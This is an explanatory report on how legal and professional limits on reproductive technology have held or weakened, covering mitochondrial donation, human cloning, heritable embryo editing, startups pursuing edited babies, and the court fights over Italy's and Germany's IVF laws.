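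Follow-up is still short. The oldest child was just over two years old, according to Scientific American's *Eight Healthy Children Born Using Three-Person IVF Technique*, and only two children had completed the formal 18-month assessment. Newcastle Hospitals says the team will offer checks up to age five. Those checks will end too early to detect diseases that begin in adolescence or adulthood, or any effect on the next generation. Two of the three children with detectable faulty DNA are girls, who could pass it on.

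The results still count against the most alarming safety predictions. Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist in California, warned in 2012 that moving a nucleus into another woman's egg "could trigger all kinds of devastating problems". He called the results impressive in *Early encouraging mitochondrial donation study produced 8 babies but long road ahead* (2025). But doubts remain about how well the technique prevents disease. *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies* (Costa-Borges and Wells, 2026) concluded that recent data still raise questions about its reliability. In August 2026 BioNews put the number of British children at "at least eight".

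Supporters also made a poor prediction. In 2015 the Newcastle group estimated that the technique could lead to 150 births a year if every eligible woman chose it. Herbrand argues in *Babies born with DNA from three people hailed as breakthrough* that officials risked giving families false hope by overestimating how many would benefit.

### Treatment outside the British system

Doctors had combined material from two women's eggs long before Britain changed its law. In the late 1990s, some US clinics injected fluid from donor eggs into the eggs of infertile women, hoping that fresh mitochondria would help. They achieved at least 13 pregnancies, including two in which the fetus was missing a sex chromosome, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened in 2001.

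The first known birth after spindle transfer to avoid disease took place in April 2016, before any British clinic had a licence. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children. He carried out the procedure in Mexico to avoid US regulation and said there were "no rules" there, although later legal analysis suggested he might have broken Mexican law.

Within a year, a clinic in Kyiv had used pronuclear transfer for infertility, and one of the first babies was a girl. The clinic's own doctors later found that the technique did not help women aged 37 and older (Mullin, 2019, *Controversial ‘3-Parent Baby’ Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women*). A pilot study in Greece produced six births among 25 women, but it had no control group, so nobody knows how many would have conceived with ordinary IVF. Wells's team checked seven children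 conceived this way in Greece and found the mothers' mitochondria in two of them.

Clinics are selling the treatment despite weak evidence for it. In July 2026, Nature identified clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas that were advertising it to people without mitochondrial mutations. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese account of the investigation, reports that prices at one Kyiv clinic started at $7,400. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist in London, said there was almost no evidence that infertile women's eggs had too few mitochondria or poor-quality ones. BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation* reports that the advertising has confused British patients, some of whom assume the treatment resembles routine sperm injection.

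Australia followed the British model with a 2022 law, known as Maeve's Law, that allows mitochondrial donation only to avoid mitochondrial disease, starting with research and a clinical trial. Mary Herbert, who led the Newcastle embryology work, has moved to Melbourne, where she leads a trial. In the US, a funding rider stops the FDA from considering applications for such trials.

### Has the permitted use widened?

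Britain has not widened the permitted use of mitochondrial replacement since 2015. The treatment is still only for women at high risk of passing on serious mitochondrial disease, and the HFEA had approved 35 patients by July 2025. A doctor who offered it for infertility would be breaking the law.

"Serious disease" covers more than the fatal childhood illnesses that were prominent in the campaign. Five of the eight children were from families with an inherited form of blindness. Poulton put the risk of going blind at about 20 per cent for boys in such families and 4 per cent for girls. The regulations never required the disease to be certain or fatal, so these cases are not a later widening. But they raise the same question as BRCA testing about how likely a serious disease must be to qualify.

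Some people also want to extend the technique to infertility. Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, argues that US restrictions harm infertile patients and their potential children. Herbrand mentions a suggestion that doctors test the technique on infertile women without mitochondrial disease to learn more about reversal before offering it to women who carry mutations. If Britain accepted that suggestion, it would be permitting a new use because of a safety problem with the approved one.

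Darnovsky thinks the overseas trade confirms the warning. BioEdge quotes her as saying that allowing the technique for disease "opens the door to widespread abuse by fertility clinics". British approval may have made the trade look more respectable. But the American clinics of the 1990s were already treating infertility, and the newer clinics work where the law doesn't cover the technique or is weakly enforced. These newer clinics would probably have tried it without the British vote.

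### Did it make embryo editing likelier?

Critics have some evidence linking mitochondrial replacement to embryo editing. Cussins and Lowthorp cite scholars who used Britain's decision as a precedent for other germline changes. Some scientists work on both. Mitalipov, who developed spindle transfer, led the first US team to edit human embryos with CRISPR, in 2017. The Canadian bioethicist Françoise Baylis called mitochondrial replacement "a quiet way station" where scientists could practise the fine manipulation that other germline work requires.

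Zhang founded a company, Darwin Life, to sell spindle transfer, and said a future step would be to combine it with gene editing so that parents could choose hair or eye colour or perhaps raise a child's IQ. "Everything we do is a step toward designer babies," he told MIT Technology Review in 2017. The FDA ordered the company to stop marketing the technique. After the Newcastle results, Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* repeated the concern that mitochondrial replacement could open the way to heritable gene editing.

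This evidence shows that some people wanted to go further, but not that the British decision helped them. Mitalipov and Zhang were based in the US, which has never approved mitochondrial replacement. Chinese scientists published the first experiment in editing human embryos in April 2015, two months after the Commons vote and too soon for the vote to have prompted it. He Jiankui's secret work in 2018 did not rely on any permission. CRISPR made this editing practical, and researchers developed it separately from mitochondrial replacement.

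The claim that permitting mitochondrial replacement changes attitudes is harder to dismiss, because a precedent can influence debate for years before any law changes. So far, though, no country that permits mitochondrial replacement has gone on to permit edited babies, and Britain and Australia still prohibit them. The British ban is vulnerable because it relies on a definition that a later government could change. Freeman told Parliament in 2014 that the department would keep its definition "under review".

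## Human cloning and heritable genome editing

Cloning uses much the same technique as mitochondrial replacement, but the nucleus comes from a body cell, so the child would have the nuclear DNA of one existing person instead of a mixture from two parents. Critics of IVF most often warned that it would lead to cloning and the editing of inherited genes. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child, but three children have been born from embryos that a Chinese scientist edited.

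### Why nobody has cloned a person

In May 1971, James Watson predicted in The Atlantic that if nobody intervened, a cloned human would probably be born within 20 to 50 years, or between 1991 and 2021. The British biologist John Gurdon had already cloned frogs, and Watson expected IVF to give laboratories a supply of human eggs.

The forecast looked sound in February 1997, when the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within a year, the American physicist Richard Seed said he would clone a person. In 2001, the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos promised a cloned baby within about two years. In December 2002, Clonaid, a company linked to a sect that believes aliens created humanity, claimed that a cloned baby had been born, but it never let anyone test the child's DNA.

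Animal experiments show why doctors were reluctant to try cloning a person. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 eggs that the Roslin team had fused with adult cells. An adult cell's DNA carries chemical marks that keep many genes switched off, and the egg often fails to reset them, so most cloned embryos die and some of those that survive to birth are sick. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. With cells from a monkey fetus, they transferred 79 embryos to 21 females and obtained two healthy babies. With adult cells, which would be needed to copy an adult, they transferred 181 embryos to 42 females, and the only two babies born soon died.

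The technique has improved since Dolly. In 2013 Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon made cloned human embryos that developed far enough to yield stem cells, and in 2024 a Chinese team described a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than three years. Cloning a person may therefore now be feasible, although an attempt would probably put many women through failed pregnancies.

Few people have a reason to accept that risk. Donor eggs and sperm already serve most people who cannot use their own, and a clone of a dead child would grow up as a different person, not the copy a grieving parent might want. Some owners do pay about $50,000 to clone a dog, so some people want copies, but failures in dog cloning harm animals rather than people. In Gallup's polls, only about one in ten Americans has called human cloning morally acceptable.

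Many countries also banned reproductive cloning. Britain did so in 2001, within weeks of a court ruling that cloned embryos fell outside the 1990 Act. But the US and some other countries with capable clinics have no national ban, so bans cannot be the whole explanation. The high failure rate was probably the main reason, since it also deterred doctors where cloning was legal and gave legislators a reason for a ban that they could all accept. If cloning becomes safe, the laws and the lack of demand will matter more, and it is not yet known whether they would be enough to prevent it.

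### Why cloning drew bans

Cloning was an easy target for legislators. It is asexual reproduction, which seemed further from ordinary family life than IVF, and the public wrongly imagined that it would produce duplicates of people. Scientists also wanted to clone embryos and destroy them to obtain stem cells for research, so opponents of abortion had a reason to fight cloning even if no clone was ever born.

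In the US, that third feature also prevented a national ban. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban cloning for both research and reproduction. The Senate passed neither bill, because many senators wanted to protect the research. A ban on reproductive cloning alone would have had wide support, but opponents of embryo research would not accept it. Several states passed their own bans.

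A child born from an edited embryo still has two genetic parents, unlike a clone. By the time CRISPR arrived, scientists could also make stem cells from skin and edit those, so research on treatments did not depend on making embryos. American opponents of heritable editing had less reason to demand a statute, and after 2015 a funding rider was stopping clinical trials. The contrast between cloning and editing is weaker outside the US, since many countries prohibit both.

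This history suggests that American legislators will react most strongly to techniques that visibly destroy embryos. Pronuclear transfer uses up a fertilised donor egg for each embryo it makes. Growing eggs from skin cells could let a couple create hundreds of embryos and discard nearly all of them. Editing to prevent a serious single-gene disease might provoke less opposition than either, even though it changes the germline more deliberately.

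### How the germline barrier weakened

The distinction between somatic and germline changes became policy before anyone could safely make either kind. Scientists began discussing gene therapy seriously in the early 1970s. In 1980 the heads of three national Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations wrote to President Carter about the dangers of genetic engineering. A presidential commission replied in 1982 with *Splicing Life*, which treated somatic therapy much like other new medicine and urged greater caution about inherited changes. In 1985 the committee that reviewed gene therapy for the NIH said it would not consider germline proposals for the time being. Doctors began the first approved gene therapy trial in 1990, and a Council of Europe treaty prohibited germline changes in 1997.

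The line helped somatic therapy go ahead, because doctors could use it to assure people that they would not alter future generations. According to Evans, it later weakened because the people in the debate changed, and so did the questions they argued about. At first, theologians and scientists asked whether people should redesign the species at all. As the question moved to advisory committees, bioethicists relied on a few principles drawn largely from medicine, such as respecting patients' choices and avoiding harm. Those principles apply well to an individual patient but poorly to the species, so the objection that remained was mostly about safety.

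CRISPR soon challenged that objection. In April 2015 scientists in Guangzhou reported using it on 86 human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Only a few had the intended repair. That December, science academies from the US, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organisers declared that clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They also wanted the position revisited regularly.

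Fourteen months later, the US National Academies replaced this with a list of conditions under which clinical trials might be permissible. Trials would be limited to parents with no reasonable alternative. Doctors could edit only genes convincingly shown to cause or strongly predispose people to a serious disease, and could change them only to versions already common in the population. Trials would also need preclinical evidence, strict oversight and follow-up over several generations. The Academies opposed enhancement and called for continuing public input, but they no longer made trials wait for broad consensus.

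The academies had gone from ruling out all inherited changes to ruling out only those for enhancement, and researchers who met the conditions could in principle proceed with other changes. In Evans's terms, a barrier had become a speed bump. This supports the critics' account of how such limits weaken, although the academies could reply that their conditions were so strict that no team met them.

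### The births of 2018

He Jiankui, who worked at a university in Shenzhen, did not meet them either. He used CRISPR to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV and their mother did not, but clinics could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm. His own data showed that neither twin had the natural mutation he was trying to reproduce and that one still had an unaltered copy of the gene.

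According to Scientific American, he spent three years in prison for breaking medical rules and had to pay a fine of three million yuan, then worth about $430,000. The court also revealed that a third edited child had been born. In January 2026 he said that all three children were healthy, but nobody has independently evaluated them, according to The New York Times (2026).

The barrier failed to protect these children. China's guidelines prohibited what the scientist who edited their genomes did but set no criminal penalty for it, and investigators found that he had forged the ethical review. Several American scientists knew of his plans and did not report them to the authorities.

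Later events suggest that the limit held after this breach. Other laboratories had the same tools, yet no other births from edited embryos are known. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, and he did not go ahead. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* recounts that the organisers of a third international summit, in London in 2023, still found both the safety evidence and the public debate insufficient.

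The world learned of the 2018 births because the scientist wanted credit for them, and someone who preferred secrecy might not be caught. But if those births had made others acceptable, open imitators should have appeared within eight years, and so far people have only said they would like to try. The reasons that official bodies gave for the rule did weaken, but that happened before the births.

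### What the American rider forbids

The US barrier to clinical use of heritable genome editing is a rider of about 100 words in the law that funds the FDA. Normally, a sponsor who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people applies to the FDA, and the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging an application for research that intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. The law also treats any such application as never received, so the 30-day period never starts and the FDA cannot assess or approve the trial.

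Congress first passed the rider in December 2015. It is separate from the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which withholds federal money from research that creates or destroys embryos. The 2015 rider does not restrict privately funded laboratory research, but anyone in the US who transferred an edited embryo to a womb would be running an unauthorised trial. Its wording also covers mitochondrial replacement in embryos that could pass the change on.

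In 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider on embryo editing out of its draft spending bill, but the full committee restored it within weeks. By spring 2026, when Undark described the rider as still in force, Congress had renewed it every year for about a decade. That year's FDA funding ran to 30 September. After that, the rider depends on the next spending law or on a stopgap, which normally carries existing riders forward. Congress could end the rider by leaving it out of a new spending law, without a separate vote on embryo editing.

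Ben Hurlbut, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, credits the rider with having "held a line" while society discusses what it wants. He also thinks scientists have lost interest in that discussion. The rider may have contributed to this, because Congress can renew it each year without deciding whether the ban should be permanent.

### Editing single letters

Two teams reported in 2026 that they had edited human embryos with far less damage than CRISPR causes. CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA and leaves the cell to join the ends, which early embryos do badly. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the whole chromosome. Base editing nicks only one strand and chemically changes a single DNA letter. *Highly efficient and precise base editing in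 discarded human tripronuclear embryos* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) had already reported using it in human embryos.

Egli's team described its work in a June 2026 preprint, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues). The team disabled the gene PCSK9, a change that lowers cholesterol. It also altered the DNA that controls HBG1 and HBG2 so that an adult would keep making fetal haemoglobin, which eases sickle cell disease. The embryos did not carry a disease that needed correcting. The team chose these genes because other researchers had studied the same edits in body cells.

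The Cambridge experiment was instead meant to find out what a gene does by disabling it. Bower, Orsi and colleagues (2026) report in *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* that embryos without the gene, NANOG, could not properly form the tissue that becomes the body, though they could still form the cells that lead to the placenta and yolk sac. According to the University of Cambridge, the team worked under an HFEA licence and kept the embryos for no more than six and a half days.

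| | Columbia | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Intended edit present | PCSK9: 65 of 77 cells | NANOG: 39 of 46 biopsies |
| Late-stage development | 8 of 25 embryos became a morula or blastocyst | 12 of 28 began to form a blastocyst |
| Uneven editing | 7 of 9 embryos were mosaic | 22 of 46 biopsies had one edited copy or a mixture |
| Chromosome damage at the target | None in 117 cells in the preprint | None detected in 23 biopsies |
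| Edits elsewhere | Up to 37% of DNA reads at the worst site | 0.15% or less at ten predicted sites |

The Columbia figures in the first two rows come from embryos that received the editor as a protein one day after fertilisation. When the team supplied it as RNA, which cells use to make protein, none of 19 embryos developed past the first few cell divisions. The 37 per cent figure applies to the HBG edit. With the PCSK9 edit, the team found unintended changes at only one site in embryos, at a rate below 1 per cent, so the danger depends heavily on which stretch of DNA an editor targets.

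Mosaicism means cells within one embryo differ genetically. By the day after fertilisation, the embryo has copied its chromosomes, so the editor has to change four copies of PCSK9 instead of two, and it often misses some. Jerabek and colleagues think editing about five to twelve hours after fertilisation, before the copying, would solve this, but they had too few suitable embryos to show that it works.

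A biopsy cannot reliably rule out mosaicism. If 10 per cent of an embryo's cells carry a harmful edit and are evenly mixed with the rest, a five-cell sample has a 59 per cent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of containing none of them, and a ten-cell sample has a 35 per cent chance. Real embryos are harder to judge because clinics sample only the outer layer.

The Columbia study, published in September, was less encouraging than its preprint. The preprint's title referred to editing "without chromosomal alterations", but AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that the team had found large deletions, though much less often than with CRISPR. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* calls the method "not safe to use in the clinic". Stepan Jerabek,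 the study's first author, said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that the aim was to understand how embryos repair DNA, not to develop a way to modify them.

Some outside scientists, including Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, still saw the work as a step towards enhancement. Komor told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Egli disagreed that the work would lead to enhancement, because the risks he found would be unjustifiable without a medical need.

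He also thinks there is a limit of perhaps three to five edits in one embryo, which would rule out rewriting the thousands of variants that influence height or intelligence. Editing PCSK9 is harder to classify as treatment or enhancement, because disabling the gene would lower an ordinary child's risk of heart disease without repairing a mutation. Jerabek and colleagues note that neither of their edits would meet the official recommendation to introduce only common, naturally occurring variants.

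### The companies

Until 2025 no company had publicly announced plans to make edited babies. Several then did so within months.

| Company | What it said it would do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Genomics, first called Manhattan Project | Prevent serious genetic disease, starting with tests in mice | Closed |
| Bootstrap Bio | Make people's lives better, including through intelligence | Continued to advertise its aims in spring |
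| Preventive | Find out whether editing can safely correct devastating conditions | Active in spring, with outside investors |
| Origin Genomics | Develop germline treatments and offer mitochondrial replacement if the law allows | Testing its technology on cells in September |

Cathy Tie, co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, told the US broadcaster NPR in 2025, "We draw the line at disease prevention." The company planned to move from mice to primates, then to human cells and finally to embryos, according to NPR's story, which Michigan Public republished. Biopolitical Times' *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that the company stopped work at the end of 2025 after a dispute between its founders. Tie launched Origin Genomics in March 2026. She has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved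 treatments, as a way around the federal restrictions. Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin was still at the laboratory-testing stage that September.

Chase Denecke, who runs Bootstrap Bio, has been more open about enhancement. He said on a podcast that preventing illness was not enough, and Undark reports that his company considered gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Lucas Harrington, Preventive's co-founder, has limited his stated aim to disease. Preventive, whose investors include the cryptocurrency billionaire Brian Armstrong, was reportedly considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates.

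The companies' statements are weak evidence of what they will achieve. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, Max Berry of another company, Nucleostream, estimated that a well-funded team could produce a pregnancy abroad in 12 to 24 months. But three professional societies for cell and gene therapy estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

Companies that sell embryo tests have begun to support research on embryo editing. Genomic Prediction helped to pay for the Columbia study, and Nucleus Genomics will support the next stage, which includes tests on embryos of about 100 cells. A Nucleus spokeswoman told The New York Times that such technologies were part of a future "Genetic Optimization" stack. This is stronger evidence of a slippery slope than any resemblance between testing and editing, because embryo testing created the companies that now finance editing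 research. But the research they have funded so far has revealed new dangers as well as making progress.

### A moratorium or regulated use

In May 2025 the three societies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) favours at least a temporary moratorium that leaves laboratory research free to continue. They argue for a pause because an error could pass to every later generation and some harms might appear only after birth. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing specialist at Berkeley, adds that most couples can already avoid the same diseases through ordinary IVF with embryo testing, which has a long safety record.

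Testing cannot help a very small number of couples, including those in which both partners have two faulty copies of the same recessive gene and those in which one partner has two faulty copies of a dominant gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which Undark cites, estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen US births a year. There might be 200 such couples in India for beta thalassaemia, and perhaps thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

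Berry drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. He told the Berkeley meeting that germline modification is only for enhancement, since testing already deals with nearly all serious disease. Berry supports editing, but on this point he agreed with critics, who have long suspected that the medical case for it is a route to other uses. Hurlbut worries that once some parents had enhanced children, others might feel obliged to do the same even if they did not want to.

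Paula Amato, who advises Preventive, makes the best case for regulated use. She would begin with couples who cannot have an unaffected embryo and later include those who produce very few embryos. If one parent has one copy of a dominant disease gene, each embryo has a one in two chance of inheriting the disease, and a couple with three embryos has a one in eight chance that all are affected. If both parents carry a recessive disease, those chances are one in four and one in 64. Editing could spare some of these couples repeated cycles of IVF.

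Editing an embryo would also be cheaper than treating a patient later. Harrington has estimated that it could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas somatic gene therapies routinely cost millions per patient and can provoke dangerous immune reactions. Eriona Hysolli, Tie's former co-founder, argues that once editing is safe, refusing to stop a harmful mutation would be less ethical than stopping it. Allowing embryo editing at home might also make Próspera less appealing.

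With Amato's second group, but not her first, doctors would have to expose all of a couple's embryos to the editor, including the healthy ones, because current methods edit an embryo before a clinic can test it. She compares this to giving preventive HIV drugs to healthy people at high risk. Unlike an edited child, however, those adults can consent to the treatment and stop it.

Polls give politicians little guidance. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of gene editing to treat a serious condition that a baby would have at birth. But majorities in 16 of them considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

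For now, both camps oppose starting a pregnancy. Amato said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical readiness, and the September results give reason to expect a longer wait. Supporters of a moratorium have the stronger case as long as nobody can check a whole embryo for mosaicism without destroying it. If someone solves that problem, couples with no alternative will have a serious claim to treatment, and a fixed ten-year moratorium would be harder to defend than a rule that lists what researchers must first prove.

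## Which kinds of rules held, and why

The dispute over a ten-year moratorium on embryo editing is partly about which kinds of rules last. The table compares thirteen limits, most from the cases already described. The "Within reach" column gives the date when someone could first have crossed each limit.

| Line | Type of rule | Drawn | Within reach | What happened | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
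| UK 14-day limit | Number in statute, with a licensing body | 1990 | 2016 | Held; the regulator wants 28 days and an independent ethics body wants 30 | Parliament |
| UK embryo testing | Case-by-case approval | 1990 | 1990 | Widened, but only for medical purposes; a few patients avoid it through foreign scoring | HFEA for conditions, Parliament for purposes |
| German ban on embryo testing | Criminal prohibition | 1990 | 1990 | Court narrowed it in 2010; parliament replaced it in 2011 | Parliament |
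| Italy's Law 40 | Bans in statute | 2004 | Before 2004 | Patients avoided it abroad; court removed its main bans in 2009–2015 | Parliament, Constitutional Court |
| Indian ban on revealing fetal sex | Criminal prohibition | 1994 | Before 1994 | Doctors often breached it | Parliament |
| UK ban on reproductive cloning | Criminal prohibition | 2001 | Perhaps now | No known attempt | Parliament |
| Dickey-Wicker amendment | Funding ban | 1996 | Before 1996 | Held for federal money; states and private funders avoided it | Congress, every year |
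| US block on trials of edited embryos | Budget rider | 2015 | By 2018 | Held; a House subcommittee tried to drop it in 2019 | Congress, every year |
| Stem cell society's 14-day limit | Professional guideline | 2006 | 2016 | Society dropped it in 2021 | The society |
| US guidance against embryo sex selection | Professional guideline | 1994 | Before 1994 | Many clinics ignored it; society left the choice to clinics in 2015 | The society |
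| Chinese rule against implanting edited embryos | Government guideline | 2003 | By 2018 | One scientist breached it in 2018; a crime since 2021 | Government |
| Pause on recombinant DNA research | Voluntary moratorium | 1974 | Before 1974 | No known breach; scientists ended it in 1975 and adopted safety rules | The scientists |
| Summit statement against edited births | Voluntary moratorium | 2015 | By 2018 | US academies relaxed it in 2017; one scientist breached it in 2018 | The science academies |

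The type of rule is only a limited guide to whether it will hold. Nobody is known to have broken the criminal ban on cloning, but many Indian doctors broke the criminal ban on revealing a fetus's sex. A 14-day limit remains in a British statute, but a scientific society dropped the same limit from its guidelines. Italy and Germany help explain these differences, because both passed strict IVF laws and lost important parts of them in court.

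### How Italy's courts dismantled Law 40

Italy had no comprehensive law on IVF until 2004. The Italian Constitutional Court's *Judgment No 69 Year 2025* recounts that parliament wanted to end this "legal limbo" and keep treatment close to natural conception. The 2004 law, Law 40, allowed treatment only for infertile couples of different sexes who were married or living together. It banned donor eggs and sperm, and clinics could create at most three embryos in a cycle and had to transfer them all at once. Opponents forced a referendum on repeal in 2005, but it failed because Italian law requires half of all voters to take part and many priests had encouraged Catholics to stay at home, according to the civil rights group Liberties.

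Patients then challenged the law, and Italy's Constitutional Court removed three of its main restrictions. In 2009 it struck down the three-embryo rule to protect women's health. In 2014 it ended the ban on donors for infertile couples, reasoning that a law meant to remedy infertility could not sensibly exclude the people with the most serious form of it. In 2015 it opened IVF to fertile couples who carried a serious genetic disease. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled against Italy in 2012 in a case brought by one such couple. These couples could already lawfully end an affected pregnancy, which the Italian judges called "undeniably more traumatic" than testing an embryo first.

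The court then refused to extend treatment to female couples in 2019 and to single women in 2025. In its view, admitting people who were not medically infertile would change the purpose of the law, and that decision belonged to parliament. It added that the constitution did not prevent parliament from making the change.

The lawyers in the 2025 case could cite a 2023 ruling in which the court let a woman use a frozen embryo although her relationship had ended and the father wanted to withdraw his consent. The judges distinguished that case because an embryo already existed and the woman had already accepted the risks of treatment. A single Italian woman may therefore have a child from an embryo made with a former partner, but not from donor sperm. That result is awkward, but it shows that a court can treat like cases alike and still limit what it allows.

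Parliament could have settled these questions itself, but Progress Educational Trust's *New Italian guidelines allow single women to transfer embryos* notes that Italian lawmakers have never revisited the law's principles, so most of its content has changed through individual lawsuits.

### Germany and the doctor who reported himself

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 treated any totipotent cell (one that can still develop into a whole organism) as an embryo. Removing such a cell for a test was a crime, and doctors generally understood the Act to ban all embryo testing. *Fighting in the legal grey area* (Benöhr-Laqueur, 2011) describes how that understanding collapsed.

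In 2005 and 2006, a Berlin gynaecologist tested embryos for three couples at risk of passing on hereditary disease. He transferred the healthy embryos and left the others to die, and one of the women had a healthy baby. In January 2006 he reported himself to the authorities. *Court allows preimplantation genetic diagnosis in Germany* (Tuffs, 2010) explains that he wanted to clarify the law. A Berlin court acquitted him in 2009, and prosecutors appealed.

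In July 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the Berlin doctor's acquittal. The judgment, BGH (2010), depended on which cells he had taken. In 1990 doctors tested embryos two or three days after fertilisation, when each cell may still be totipotent, meaning able to form an organism. The Berlin doctor had waited until the embryo had between 40 and 80 cells and sampled the outer layer, whose cells have lost that ability. Legislators had not foreseen this method, so they had neither allowed nor forbidden it, and German courts may punish only what a law has already defined as a crime. The judges left in place the ban on testing totipotent cells and said that selecting embryos without limit, for example by sex, was still prohibited.

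Benöhr-Laqueur calls totipotence a "definition trap". Nobody knows exactly when human cells lose it. Animal experiments suggest they lose it around the eight-cell stage, when clinics elsewhere were doing their biopsies. A German doctor who tested an embryo on the third day could not be sure whether the test was a crime.

The ruling forced parliament to act. Members drafted three bills, ranging from a total ban to testing for severe genetic defects, and chose the most permissive. *Legal Regulation of PGD in Germany*, from the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, dates the new section of the Act to December 2011 and the ordinance that put it into practice to February 2014. An ethics commission must now approve each case before a clinic may test, under the provisions quoted in the Federal Administrative Court of Germany's *Press release no. 63/2020 of 5 November 2020*. This approval system,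 which replaced a criminal ban, is itself backed by criminal law.

The Local's *Green light given to gene testing IVF embryos* (2010) reported an estimate that only several hundred couples a year needed the change. But their doctors had a strong argument. German law already let a woman have tests during pregnancy and end the pregnancy because of the results. Jan-Steffen Krüssel, who chaired the German Society for Reproductive Medicine, said in the article that he saw no difference between that and testing the embryo. In both Germany and Italy, a ban on embryo testing was hard to defend when the law on abortion was more permissive.

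### Patients who go abroad

Neither country could stop its citizens from leaving. In Medical Xpress' *Italy scraps ban on donor-assisted reproduction* (2014), the lawyer who brought the case estimated that at least 4,000 infertile Italian couples went abroad for a donor in 2012. She also said that Italians made up 62 per cent of couples seeking this treatment in Spain, which is hard to believe unless she was counting only foreigners. Demand within Italy became visible after the ban ended. *Exploring the pros and cons of new approaches for gamete cross-border donation* reports more than 16,000 donor-egg cycles there since then, and donors are still scarce.

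The best European figures come from clinics' reports to national registries. *ART in Europe, 2019* counted 33,003 cycles for foreign patients in 13 countries, just over half of them with donor eggs. Patients most often said they travelled for cheaper treatment (43.0 per cent), followed by the poor quality of treatment at home (29.7 per cent). Only 13.8 per cent said that their own country prohibited what they wanted. If that share applies to all the cycles, legal bans account for about 4,550 of them.

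These numbers are rough. The share citing a legal ban had been 21.1 per cent a year earlier, and the registries lacked reliable data on where patients came from. The numbers suggest that most people who travel are not escaping a ban, but travel can still matter a great deal for a particular ban. Belgian clinics once treated about 2,100 foreign patients a year, and the largest group were French women seeking donor sperm when France refused it to single women and lesbian couples.

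A ban that patients can avoid by travelling reduces the practice without ending it, and the burden falls mostly on people who cannot afford the trip. When the Florence court referred the single women's case to the Constitutional Court in 2024, it argued that Law 40 discriminated against women too poor to go abroad.

### Testing the possible causes

A countable limit makes a rule harder to cheat or argue about, but it does not keep a rule in place if the rule hurts identifiable people. Warnock wanted a number because anyone can count days, and the German case shows the danger of relying on a property that nobody can measure. But Italy's limit of three embryos was just as easy to count, and it lasted five years. Doctors could name women it had harmed. The 14-day limit has not faced that problem, because no embryo researcher can name a patient who would be well today if the research had continued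 until day 20.

Limits are also easier to enforce when everyone has to get approval through a single process, as with British embryo licensing. India's registration of ultrasound clinics is a much weaker control, because a doctor can reveal a fetus's sex without leaving a trace. British control of polygenic testing is weak because the scoring takes place abroad. Approval systems also depend on honesty, and He Jiankui forged the ethical approval he had to show for his experiment.

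Several of the rules held because demand was weak. Few people want a clone, and South Korean parents did not go back to selecting boys when the last legal restriction was lifted. But the amount of demand is a poor guide to whether a rule will hold. Demand from a few hundred couples a year was enough to end a German ban, while many American scientists wanted federal money for embryo research and have gone without it for 30 years. Courts could remedy the grievances of the German doctor and the Italian couples, but American researchers have no right to a grant, and British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

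The number of people able to do what a rule forbids matters most when the rule is voluntary. In 1974 only a small group of laboratories could combine DNA from different organisms, and their leaders knew one another. A pause that relied on reputation was enough, and it had to last only until a conference the following year. By 2018 far more scientists could edit an embryo, and the voluntary limit failed when one of them ignored the summit statement. Even if the number of capable people stays the same, a longer pause may therefore be more likely to fail.

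Penalties seem to matter less than the chance of getting caught. Doctors can be imprisoned under Indian law, but few are convicted. Nobody has tested Britain's ten-year maximum sentence for breaking the 14-day limit, so we can't tell whether it deters researchers or is unnecessary. In Germany the penalty weakened the rule, because judges have to read a criminal law more narrowly than a licence condition. The best evidence that penalties do matter comes from China. Its guideline set no criminal penalty and failed, and no one is known to have repeated the experiment since the scientist who broke the guideline went to prison. But his disgrace among other scientists could also explain that.

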